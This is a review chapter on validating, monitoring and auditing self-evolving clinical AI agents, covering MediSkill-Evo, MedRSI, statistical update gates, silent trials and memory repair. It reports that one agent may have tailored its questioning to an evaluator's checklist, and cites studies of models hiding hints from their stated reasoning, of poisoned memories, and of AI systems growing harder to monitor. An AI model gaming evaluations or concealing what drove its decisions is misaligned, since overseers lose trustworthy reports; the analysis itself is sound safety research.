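### The agent's decisions shape its later records

Suppose an agent has learned to attribute breathlessness in young women to anxiety, so it seldom orders a scan for them. A 26-year-old with a blood clot in her lung goes home with a diagnosis of panic attack. She collapses a week later and an ambulance takes her to a different hospital, so the first hospital's record still lists the wrong diagnosis. The next version of the agent learns from that record and rates anxiety as an even more likely cause in such patients.

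If $r$ is the true share of such patients who have a clot and $s$ is the share of those clots that the agent looks for, the records will show a rate of

$$\hat{r} = r \times s$$

If 4% of patients have a disease but the agent scans only half of those affected, the records will show a rate of 2%. If the agent's next version responds by halving its scans, the recorded rate will fall to 1%, and the disease will seem to become rarer even though just as many people have it.

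In radiology, He and colleagues describe the same loop. If an AI-assisted report misses a subtle collapsed lung, the words "no acute findings" enter the patient's record, and later models learn that such an X-ray is normal. Their X-ray experiment shows that a closed loop can wreck a model, but every report came from a machine and no doctor corrected them. Hospitals are far from that situation, though the share of machine-written text is growing. According to figures they cite, 31.5% of American hospitals were using generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to start soon.

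The loop's effect in live hospitals has been argued but not measured. Marking which passages an AI wrote would let developers leave them out of training, but the data would still lack results from scans that nobody ordered.

### Errors gather in small groups

Inflamed skin often looks red on pale skin but purple or brown on dark skin. An agent whose memory holds 950 rashes on pale skin and 50 on dark skin will retrieve mostly lessons about redness, whatever the patient's skin color. Its overall accuracy can hide the harm. If 5% of patients have dark skin and their error rate rises from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point, and it would still rise if accuracy for everyone else improved by two points.

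Model collapse can make a small imbalance bigger. When He and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on its own chest X-rays, the share of male patients rose from 53% to 70% in four generations, and ages clustered around 60. Adding real images reduced the skew. The team expects diagnostic software trained on such images to serve women, young adults and the elderly worse, but didn't measure this. The rash example is also untested, although developers could easily test it by reporting accuracy separately for each group.

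### MediSkill-Evo's safeguards

*MediSkill-Evo*, from August 2026, is the main attempt to protect a clinical agent from such failures. It separates four kinds of knowledge: clinical strategies, rules about the process of care, rules about what counts as evidence, and procedures for reading images. A clinical lesson can't override the rules about evidence, so the agent isn't allowed to treat a missing ultrasound as a normal one.

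1. If a process rule requires a step, such as asking about allergies before prescribing, the agent takes it.
2. Otherwise, the LLM proposes three possible actions.
3. The software rejects any that rely on missing evidence or break a safety rule.
4. An LLM critic scores the rest, and the agent takes the best one.
5. Before the agent gives its final plan, further LLM checks look for dangers such as drug allergies. If the plan keeps failing, the system withholds it and calls a human.

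Safety comes first in the sense that an action rejected at step 3 stays rejected, whatever its score. In the ranking at step 4, safety has a weight of only 0.18, less than the weight for agreement with the evidence, but a low safety score is also penalized.

The developers trained the agent on 700 simulated consultations based on MIMIC-IV records and froze it for testing. They compared it with a plain agent without memory and with several other agents that learn. A critical failure is a serious mistake in diagnosis, treatment or judging how urgent a case is.

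| Critical failures | Plain agent | Best other learning agent | MediSkill-Evo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 consultations, Qwen3.6-Flash | 31.0% | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| 300 consultations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0% | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 180 stress tests, Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

On the ordinary consultations, the improvement is large with both LLMs, but one critical failure in every six patients is still far too many. The stress tests are variants of 30 cases in which the software delays or withholds some of the information. In these tests, MediSkill-Evo had five critical failures and the plain agent had two. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that MediSkill-Evo helped.

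A smaller comparison on 100 cases suggests that the process rules matter most. The complete system had 13 critical failures, while the version without memory had 30. Removing only the process rules raised the number to 36, so the remaining lessons alone may have been no better than no memory.

The same LLM that played the doctor did most of the marking, and no clinician checked its verdicts. The agent may also have learned to tailor its behaviour to the marking. It covered 98% of the history questions on the evaluator's list, compared with about 12% for the best rival using the same LLM. In a published transcript, it asks about medicines, allergies, alcohol, tobacco, drugs, travel, family history and pregnancy in a single question. That covers a checklist efficiently, but a patient in severe pain may answer only the last part.

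The system also tests each new lesson by replaying the consultations that produced it. As with Agent Hospital's retest, passing is weak evidence that the lesson will work for other patients. The developers acknowledge this, and write that their results "do not establish clinical safety". They also don't report how the agent performs for different groups of patients. In a real hospital, they would treat a learned rule only as advice unless a guideline or an expert policy supported it and independent tests justified enforcing it.

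### Fixed agents can become unsafe too

An agent that never changes can also be unsafe. Zhu and colleagues list drift across hospitals and scanners among the conditions that a clinical agent must handle. Guidelines change as well, and an agent frozen last year will keep recommending an antibiotic after the local bacteria have become resistant to it.

Software can become misleading without any change to its code. Suppose a fixed model detects 80% of flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In winter, when 20% of people with a cough have flu, about 67% of its positive results are correct:

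$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.67$$

In summer, when 1% have flu, the figure is about 7%.

A similar problem occurred in April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm because the pandemic had changed its patients and the alarm was going off too often. The fixed LLMs in VeriSim's simulations also became less accurate when their patients changed.

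An agent that keeps learning might adapt to such changes, but it might also treat a bad flu season as a permanent change and diagnose flu too often in summer. A hospital could instead use an agent that developers update every few months and that stays fixed in between. To find out whether an update is worth adopting, the hospital would need to run the old and new versions on the same recent cases, including enough rare diseases to show whether the new version has become worse at diagnosing them.

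## How can an agent that keeps changing be validated?

Running the old and new versions of an agent on the same recent cases is a good test the first time. But if developers use the results to shape the next update, those cases become part of the training, and a high score on them afterward may show only that the agent works well for those patients. A self-evolving agent therefore needs a new test for every version, rather than the single good test that is enough for a fixed agent.

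### How a test set wears out

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who makes 50 changes to a prediction model and tests each one on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and kept adjusting the model in whichever direction had passed before. Although each test allowed only a 10% risk of approving a bad change, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of the simulations. AUC measures how well a model separates sick people from healthy ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By the end, the tests showed a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

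Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but the information accumulates. Each answer can lead the developer to one of two next tests, so a series of 15 has $2^{15}-1 = 32{,}767$ possible tests. The simplest correction guards against a mistake in any of them, which makes it so strict that it also rejects good changes. In a second simulation, where most changes were improvements, it approved an average of two, compared with 5.5 for the best method in the paper. That method passes a successful test's share of the permitted error on to later tests and accounts for the close similarity between successive versions.

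LLM agents have the same problem when they keep every change that raises their score. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) had small LLMs revise their own prompts for arithmetic and science questions, checking each revision on a small, reused set of problems. In runs with no real improvement to find, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes each, and 72% to 100% of these changes didn't help on new problems. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

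### MedRSI's trial period

MedRSI is the fullest attempt so far to solve this problem for a medical agent. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedRSI*, start with a general-purpose agent that runs on GPT-4o and has no medical tools. The LLM's weights and the agent's basic workflow stay fixed, and only the tools change. On the two public tasks, the agent looks for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye, and for heart disease in three-dimensional ultrasound scans. Each round goes as follows:

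1. **Diagnose.** The agent diagnoses a batch of patients, and an evaluator then compares its answers with the correct ones.
2. **Rank the failures.** An LLM judge grades how much harm each error could do.
3. **Build.** The agent groups similar failures, works out what it was missing, and writes code, combines existing tools or trains a new model.
4. **Screen.** The new tool must raise the agent's score on a separate group of patients. The system then freezes the tool, and any later edit counts as a new candidate.
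5. **Try it out.** The agent diagnoses three more cohorts of patients, with and without the tool.
6. **Register or discard.** Only a registered tool becomes available for later diagnoses.

The ranking in step 2 gives each case a priority of

$$q = e\,(1 + \lambda c)$$

where $e$ is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, $c$ is the judge's grade from 0 (negligible) to 1 (critical), and $\lambda$ is set at 2. Suppose the agent calls early glaucoma "suspect" and asks for a prompt recheck. With $c = 0.25$, the error has a priority of 1.5. If the agent sends home someone with advanced damage, $c$ is 0.75 and the priority is 2.5.

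In round 3, for example, the agent described the optic cup, a hollow in the optic disc (the head of the optic nerve), as "moderately enlarged" in 27 high-priority failures. The true ratio of cup to disc in these cases ranged from 0.42 to 0.81. The agent trained a model to outline the cup and disc, and in the next round it used the outlines and a measuring tool to calculate the ratio.

The final decision depends on two averages over the three trial cohorts:

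$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Delta P_k > 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Delta C_k \le 0$$

$\Delta P_k$ is the change in *balanced accuracy* in cohort $k$, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sick people the agent detects and the share of healthy people it clears. $\Delta C_k$ is the change in clinical cost, which is the average of $e \times c$ over all patients. A tool with gains of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.9 points averages 0.9, so the system registers it as long as clinical cost hasn't risen. A tool that did very well in screening but then scores +3, −1 and −2 averages zero, so the system discards it.

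Over 20 rounds, the agent proposed 118 tools for the two tasks. Of these, 41 passed the screen and 16 were kept after their trials. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.2% to 94.1% for glaucoma and from 56.5% to 82.3% for heart disease. MedAgent-Pro, an agent with tools designed by human experts, scores 90.4% and 77.8%.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure and repeated the glaucoma task:

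| Version | Balanced accuracy, round 20 | Balanced accuracy, round 30 | Serious or critical errors, round 20 | Tools, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MedRSI | 94.1% | 94.4% | 1.5% | 16 |
| All errors given equal priority | 88.7% | 88.3% | 4.0% | 15 |
| One trial cohort instead of three | 90.6% | 84.7% | 3.2% | 31 |
| No trials after the screen | 82.4% | 76.9% | 5.1% | 42 |
| No trials and equal priority | 77.4% | 72.7% | 6.4% | 45 |

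Without trials, the agent was slightly ahead at round 8 and then declined steadily. One tool, which scored the texture of the optic nerve's rim, had gained 6.1 points in screening, but its score depended on the camera and lighting used for those patients. The tool lowered accuracy in each of the next three cohorts, by 3.6 points on average. By then the agent was using it for 81% of glaucoma cases, and within four rounds the agent had built three more tools to process the misleading score. In the complete system, the same tool failed its trial before anything could depend on it.

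This is good evidence that a waiting period helps, although the version without trials also had far more tools to choose from, which may partly explain its worse results. When every error was given equal priority, the agent spent 63% of its early effort on borderline eyes and became better than the complete system at those, but it missed more advanced disease.

### How easily could a useless tool pass?

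A margin of 0.5 points is small compared with the effect of luck. Suppose a new tool is useless, but it changes the agent's diagnosis of one eye in ten between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. Three cohorts of 130 eyes make 390, so about 39 diagnoses change. If half the eyes are healthy, balanced accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy, and the tool's measured effect varies around zero with a standard deviation of

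$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{390}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. The chance of beating the margin is then

$$P\left(Z > \frac{0.5}{1.6}\right) \approx 0.38$$

where $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution. A useless tool passes the performance test about 38% of the time, because it needs a net gain of only two eyes.

The screen on another 130 eyes lowers the overall chance of registering a useless tool to about 17%, because such a tool raises the score there a little under half the time. The cost condition helps less, because a tool that happens to correct more diagnoses than it spoils will usually lower the clinical cost too. If the judge's five grades were equally common among the changed diagnoses, the cost condition would reduce the 38% to about 33% and the overall chance to about 15%.

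That might be tolerable for a single tool, but the agent proposes dozens. One of MedRSI's private tasks, which combines eye photographs with two other tests for glaucoma, has trial cohorts of this size. The agent built 41 candidates for it and registered six. If 20 of the 41 had been useless, and each had passed or failed independently of the others, about three would have been expected to pass, and the chance of at least one passing would have been 96%. Some of the six are still clearly useful. For example, a network that combines the three tests gained 5.1, 6.8 and 5.6 points in its trial cohorts, far more than chance would produce.

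The candidates' chance results aren't independent either, because the task has only three trial cohorts and every candidate is tested on the same 390 eyes. MedRSI also stores the trial results of rejected tools, which can inform the design of later ones. The trial patients therefore gradually become part of the training, as in the simulation with 100 cases. The team divided old data by patient rather than by date, so the "later" cohorts aren't later in time, and a trial on them can't show whether a tool will work with next year's cameras.

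A tool could also qualify on its average gain even if it made the agent worse in two cohorts out of three, since gains of +6, −2 and −2 points average 0.67. Wu and colleagues describe the rule as requiring sustained benefit, but it would do so only if it set a minimum gain for each cohort.

For heart disease, both the trials and the final test include too few people. All three trial cohorts come from 19 people, or about six each. If each person counts once, a single changed diagnosis moves a cohort's balanced accuracy by at least ten points, and the three-cohort average by more than three. The final test set also has 19 people, about seven of them with heart disease. One more correct diagnosis among those seven would raise the score by seven points, which is more than the agent's lead over MedAgent-Pro. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the score of 82.3% should extend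 about 18 points either way. The paper's interval is 79.8% to 84.8%, which is hard to reconcile with so few people.

The glaucoma result is firmer, because a rise of 38 points on 200 test images is too large to be luck. The lead over MedAgent-Pro is less certain, since only about 23 of those images show glaucoma and the lead comes from detecting about two more of them. Wu and colleagues looked at the test results only after the run had finished, so the final scores aren't biased by repeated use of the test images.

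The judge is the same model as the agent, GPT-4o, with different instructions. It grades harm, which affects what the agent works on, whether a tool passes, and how low the final clinical cost appears. It doesn't decide whether a diagnosis is right, so the accuracy figures don't depend on it. If GPT-4o underestimates some danger, the agent may overlook it and the judge may then grade the oversight as minor. Clinicians graded a calibration set as a check, but the paper gives no figure for how well they agreed with the judge.

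### What a stricter gate costs

PACE replaces the rule "keep a change if the score rose" with a statistical test based on betting. The evidence for a change starts at 1. Each time only one version gets a case right, the software multiplies the evidence by 1.5 if it was the new version and by 0.5 if it was the old one. It adopts the change if the evidence reaches 20. A change that is no improvement has at most a 5% chance of being adopted, however often the developer checks the evidence.

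Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 26$, which is above 20. If 39 diagnoses changed, as in the example above, and the evidence hadn't reached 20 earlier, the new version would need 28 wins and 11 losses. That is a net gain of 17 eyes, or 4.4 points, while MedRSI's margin requires two eyes. In ZayxShawn's experiments with one large improvement hidden among useless changes, the test adopted the improvement and almost nothing else. But a tool with a true gain of two points would usually fail the test on 390 eyes.

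The 5% applies to each change separately, so mistakes can still build up. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a different team from MedRSI's, limit the risk over the agent's whole life. One of their schedules gives the $k$-th test an error allowance of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.8% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, no matter how many tests follow. Each test needs newly sampled evidence, and the agent has no access to the evaluator or to the record of how much of the allowance it has used.

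This protection requires many patients. If one diagnosis in ten changes, the first test needs about 2,000 eyes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain, and the tenth needs about 4,300. MedRSI's entire private glaucoma collection has 1,898 eyes.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) try a middle way, limiting the *share* of adopted changes that do harm. They tested their method, TRUST, on question answering and programming. On average, 45.59% of the changes adopted under the "keep it if the score rose" rule were not improvements, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. Two versions of the lifetime limit adopted only three changes between them across all the runs. However, TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. Under the main experiment's settings, the guarantee is only that, on average, no more than 30%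 of adopted changes will lower the score by ten points or more. A hospital would want far tighter settings, which would again require more patients.

These gates all compare overall scores, so a change that corrects the agent's mistakes on ten borderline eyes but introduces mistakes on three advanced ones would look like an improvement. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the versions case by case and penalises new mistakes more heavily. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires a change to fix enough failures while leaving performance nearly unchanged on tasks the agent already handles.

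It also matters which earlier version an update is compared with. In drug trials, *bio-creep* is the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, showed that software can decline in the same way. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity (the share of sick people detected) or specificity (the share of healthy people cleared) and gained 1.25 on the other. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so after 20 updates both would be 12.5 points lower. The remedy is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far. MedRSI compares it only with the current agent, but requires a gain rather than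 allowing a small loss.

### Frozen releases and fresh patients

Developers can make validation statistically much easier by updating the agent less often. For example, they could freeze the version used with patients for three months while a separate copy keeps learning. They would then run four tests a year instead of one every night, so each test could be much larger. Each test also covers all of a release's lessons together, so it can reveal that two lessons that seem harmless cause harm in combination. But it won't show which of several hundred lessons caused a failure, and between releases the agent can go out of date like any fixed agent.

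Each release should be tested on patients whom neither the agent nor its developers have seen. This *locked* test set reveals whether the agent has overfitted to old cases and, if the patients are recent, also detects some of the changes in the patient population. Statistical corrections are a poor substitute for recent patients. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for approving a series of updates guarantee their error rates only if the patient population doesn't change.

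Fresh test sets are expensive, because specialists have to establish the right answer for every patient, and they contain few rare diseases. An agent that makes no dangerous errors on such a set could still have a fairly high rate of them, because the 95% upper confidence limit is about three divided by the number of cases (the rule of three). A hospital could therefore add a permanent collection of rare and dangerous cases. Because it would have to reuse them, it should tell the developers only whether a release passed, which makes it harder to tune the agent to those cases.

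### Silent running beside clinicians

A locked test set can still differ from live data in ways that nobody thought to check. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model they had built to predict from ultrasound images which babies' swollen kidneys need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original data. Between August and December 2020, the team ran it on new patients at a children's hospital in Toronto without showing clinicians the results. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

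The model did worse on the new images mainly because they were PNGs, while the original images were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team had first suspected differences between the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped.

Kwong and colleagues had used data from the first silent trial to repair the model, so they could no longer test it on those patients. They added those patients to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 202 others. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.92. The model was fixed during each trial, and the second trial required another round of data collection. A self-evolving agent would need to be held fixed and tested on newly collected data for each release. If it updated itself every night, it would go through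 about 150 versions during a silent trial as long as the first.

A hospital could run the next release silently while clinicians use the current one. This would catch technical faults and changes in the patient population with little risk. The comparison would also favour the current version, on top of the usual limits of silent running, because clinicians may order the tests it recommends but not those that would have shown the silent version was right.

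### Rollback and monitoring

Some faults will show up only after a release, and developers can then switch back to an earlier version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test questions, repeating them after later updates, and rolling back if drift is confirmed. The survey presents this as a requirement for developers, "not an established end-to-end defense".

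Rollback limits how long a bad change lasts, but it doesn't undo what the change has already done to patients or their records. Deleting one tool may also not be enough. When MedRSI ran without trials, removing the texture tool would have left the three tools built on it. MedRSI stores the exact versions that each tool depends on, which would let developers find and remove those three too. A fixed set of questions detects only the kinds of decline it covers, and it becomes less useful if the agent learns from the results.

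An alarm that monitors the agent's diagnoses of live patients can work like PACE's bet. Suppose the agent normally gets 10% of diagnoses wrong, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 15%. The software starts a score at 1, multiplies it by $0.15/0.10 = 1.5$ after each wrong diagnosis and by $0.85/0.90 \approx 0.94$ after each right one, and sounds the alarm when the score reaches 20. If the error rate stays at 10%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If it rises to 15%, the alarm takes about 245 patients on average. If it rises only for a group that makes up 5% of patients, and the software monitors that group separately, the hospital will treat nearly 5,000 patients on average before the alarm sounds.

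The calculation assumes that the hospital soon learns which diagnoses were wrong. It often doesn't, and the agent's own decisions affect which mistakes the hospital discovers. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), the test for adopting a change corrects for the change's effect on the data used to judge it, but the paper doesn't prove that the combined method is safe.

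Research on how hospitals monitor such systems is limited. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. It found one guideline, which contained little advice on which statistical methods to use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* likewise found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

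Frequent updates make an alarm harder to act on. If the agent sees 30 patients a day and changes every night, the 245 patients needed to detect a rise in errors will have been spread across eight different versions. The hospital could go back to the version from nine days ago, but it would lose any improvements made since then and still wouldn't know which change caused the harm.

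## Can its decisions and its changes be audited?

To find out which of an agent's changes to itself harmed patients, an investigator needs a record of every change and of what the agent did with each patient. Zhu and colleagues list auditable actions among the basic requirements for work in a real hospital.

Suppose the doctor agent is now in use, and its memory still contains the rule about blisters. An 80-year-old woman has bullous pemphigoid, and the agent diagnoses shingles. A usable log would hold at least the following (the entries are invented):

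| What the log holds | Entry for this woman |
|---|---|
| Versions of the LLM, prompt, tools and memory | Memory of 9 June, containing 412 rules |
| Information the agent saw | Age 80; three weeks of itchy, tense blisters on both arms and both thighs |
| Stored cases and rules it retrieved | Rule 57, "In patients over 60 with blisters, consider shingles first", and four past cases |
| Tool outputs | Normal kidney function |
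| Messages between agents | A checking agent wrote "consistent with stored guidance" |
| Recommendation | Shingles; antiviral tablets |
| Clinician's action | Signed the prescription unchanged after 40 seconds |

Each change also needs an entry giving its cause, test and approval. For rule 57, the cause was that the agent missed shingles in a simulated 68-year-old on 4 March. The test was a second attempt at the same case. Nobody approved the rule, because the software adds any rule that passes its test.

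### From the wrong diagnosis back to the rule

The tablets don't help, and a biopsy shows pemphigoid. An investigator can now work backwards:

1. **Check what the agent knew.** The log mentions blisters on both sides of the body. Shingles usually stays on one side, so the agent had the fact it needed.
2. **Find a suspect.** Of the five entries the agent retrieved, only rule 57 favours shingles regardless of where the blisters are.
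3. **Rerun the case.** The investigator restores the version of 9 June and runs the consultation 20 times with the rule and 20 times without it, since an LLM's answers vary. If the agent diagnoses shingles 18 times with the rule and four times without it, the rule is very probably to blame.
4. **Trace the rule to its source.** The 68-year-old had blisters around one side of her chest. The rule kept her age and dropped the location.
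5. **Look at the test.** The retest used the same woman, so it couldn't reveal what the rule had lost.

Step 3 requires the exact LLM that was running in June. If the hospital rents its LLM from a company, the company may have withdrawn it. A rerun also can't recover answers to questions the agent never asked the patient.

Retrieved entries are a likely source of an agent's errors because agents tend to copy them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The study also suggests that it matters whether entries are approved before they are stored. One of its agents answers questions about health records by writing code. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, it got 16.9% of 2,392 questions right. When it stored everything it did, it got 13.0%, and when an LLM decided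 what to store, 31.4%. It did best, at 38.9%, when it could store only answers that matched the known correct ones. In a hospital, clinicians would have to do much of that checking.

### Finding the other patients

The investigator next searches the log for every patient whose consultation retrieved rule 57. Suppose there are 140, and the agent told 22 of them that they had shingles. Rerunning those 22 consultations without the rule might change the diagnosis for six patients, and the hospital should call those six first. It should still have a clinician review the other 16, and it should check whether the rule led the agent to skip questions with the remaining 118.

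That search will miss patients whom the rule affected indirectly. The agent may have drawn a new rule from some of the 22 consultations, "Blisters in older people usually mean shingles". The new rule could then lead to a wrong diagnosis for a patient even if rule 57 never entered the prompt.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, handle this with a graph. Whenever the agent uses one entry to write another, the software adds a link from the old entry to the new one. If $F$ is the set of faulty entries, the set to withdraw is

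$$C(F) = \text{everything reachable from } F \text{ by following the links}$$

The software takes all of $C(F)$ out of use at once, then tries to rebuild each derived entry from sources that are still valid. It returns an entry to use only if the new version passes a check and doesn't depend on an entry that failed.

The team compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems on tool-use and long-term memory tasks, none of them medical. After someone deleted or corrected a source, those systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries available, and at least 92% of the agents' later actions still relied on outdated information. MemoRepair left none available, but this follows from its design, because the experiment gave it a complete set of links. An agent that paraphrases an old lesson without recording where it came from would leave links missing. MemoRepair also restored only 5% to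 45% of the derived entries it classed as repairable, depending on the task and the kind of change. A hospital that discovers a bad rule late would therefore probably lose useful lessons along with it.

### Does removing a lesson undo it?

The most direct evidence, from *MemPoison* (2026), is encouraging. Researchers planted harmful entries in agents' memories. When they removed the entry and let the agent search its memory again, more than 90% of the corrupted answers returned to the clean answer.

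*StateWise* (2026) found that agents recovered much less when the faulty entry was one they needed. They scored 80.7% for task completion with a correct record in memory, but only 45.3% after the record was corrupted and then removed. They still took fewer unsafe actions than with the corrupted version. Rule 57 is a similar case. Deleting it would protect people with pemphigoid, but the agent would probably go back to missing shingles in people like the 68-year-old. The hospital needs to replace it with a rule that mentions a painful band of blisters on one side, and test that rule like any other change.

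Deletion can also come too late for a consultation in progress. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent with three planted memories that all supported the same wrong answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still gave that answer. It recovered when the software replayed the run. If a clinical agent has already written "probable shingles" in a patient's notes, removing the rule behind that diagnosis won't change the notes, so the agent has to redo its work from the point where it retrieved the rule.

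Some errors are hard to remove because the same entry also contains accurate information. For example, an entry might correctly record that a patient's kidneys are failing but wrongly add that her antiviral dose needs no adjustment. In *memorywire* (2026), no automatic method removed such errors without destroying the accurate part, and the developers' tool sets these entries aside for a person to review. Information about each entry's source helped recovery most. Scanners that look for suspicious text did barely better than doing nothing, because they search for signs of an attack, which a plausible medical falsehood lacks.

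Repairing an agent's memory too broadly can also cause harm. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested a method that weakens suspect memories and then restores the harmless ones. A health-record agent reached 85.0% accuracy at the best setting, but only 67.4% without the restoring step.

In all these experiments, researchers planted the errors, so they knew what to remove. An error that a clinical agent learns on its own is harder to remove because someone must first notice it.

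### When the lesson is in the weights

Ren and colleagues stored DxEvolve's lessons as text partly so that clinicians could inspect and edit them. An investigator has far less to examine when an agent trains the same lessons into its weights.

| What changed | Can a clinician read it? | How to find affected patients | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored case or rule | Yes | Search the log for retrievals | Delete it and whatever the agent derived from it |
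| A tool | The code, but not a trained model inside it | Search the log for uses of the tool | Remove it and any tools built on it |
| The LLM's weights | No | Rerun patients on the versions before and after training | Retrain from an earlier copy |

Subtracting a lesson from the weights doesn't work, because everything the model learned afterwards depended on it. In simplified form, training on example $k$ changes the weights by

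$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_k(\theta_k)$$

where $g_k$ is the correction that the example calls for and $\eta$ is a small step size. The correction depends on the current weights. Suppose the missed shingles case was example 100 of 10,000. Without it, $\theta_{101}$ would have been slightly different, and so would all 9,900 corrections that followed. To get the model that would have existed without the case, developers have to return to a copy saved before example 100 and train again on the rest. If they kept no copy, they must start over.

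*Machine unlearning* tries to approximate that result with less computation, usually through further training. Evidence on agents is limited. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three direct tests, which differ in what was removed and how the removal was checked. None of them covered traces that the agent's earlier tool calls had left in files, messages or outside services.

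### What the agent's explanation is worth

The agent's own account of its reasoning is the easiest part of a log to read. For the woman with pemphigoid, the agent might write that her age and blisters make shingles likely, without mentioning rule 57. An investigator who relied on this explanation would conclude that the agent had misjudged the symptoms, and might never check the agent's memory.

Researchers test such accounts by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete explanation would mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026) cites these figures in *Lie to Me* and repeats the test on 12 open models with 498 exam questions. When a hint had changed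 the answer, individual models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time.

In Young's keyword counts, the models also acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working and about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. A hospital should therefore store the working wherever the LLM's supplier provides it. These percentages are uncertain, however, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

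Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a medical version in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, using 100 MedQA questions and three commercial models. The hint stated an answer outright, for example "The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Chose the wrong answer that the hint named | Drop in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
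| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Retrieved rules are also short texts in the prompt that point towards an answer, so agents may well leave them out of their explanations too. None of these studies tested that directly.

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This result is weaker evidence than the hint test, because a typical case of appendicitis contains several clues, and a model that loses one can still reach the diagnosis from the others.

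*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test can mislead. Reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and a model may mention a hint while checking an answer it would have given anyway. An audit needs to establish what caused a decision, and both points are reasons not to rely on the explanation alone for that. The problem may also grow, since monitors often rely on reading an AI system's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such systems possible to monitor are weakening. An explanation can still suggest which entry to remove in the next rerun.

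### Which agent made the mistake?

With a team of agents, the investigator also has to work out where the error entered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ put right. The mistake is decisive if

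$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run contains several decisive errors, the team blames the earliest. In the case of the 72-year-old woman with giant cell arteritis, one agent leaves her jaw pain out of the merged report, and another, which should check the report against her history, misses the omission. Correcting either mistake would have led to the correct diagnosis. By the team's definition, the agent that wrote the report is at fault, although the hospital might do better to fix the checking.

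Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams doing general tasks such as web research. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible for each one. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked LLMs to do the same task from the logs. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

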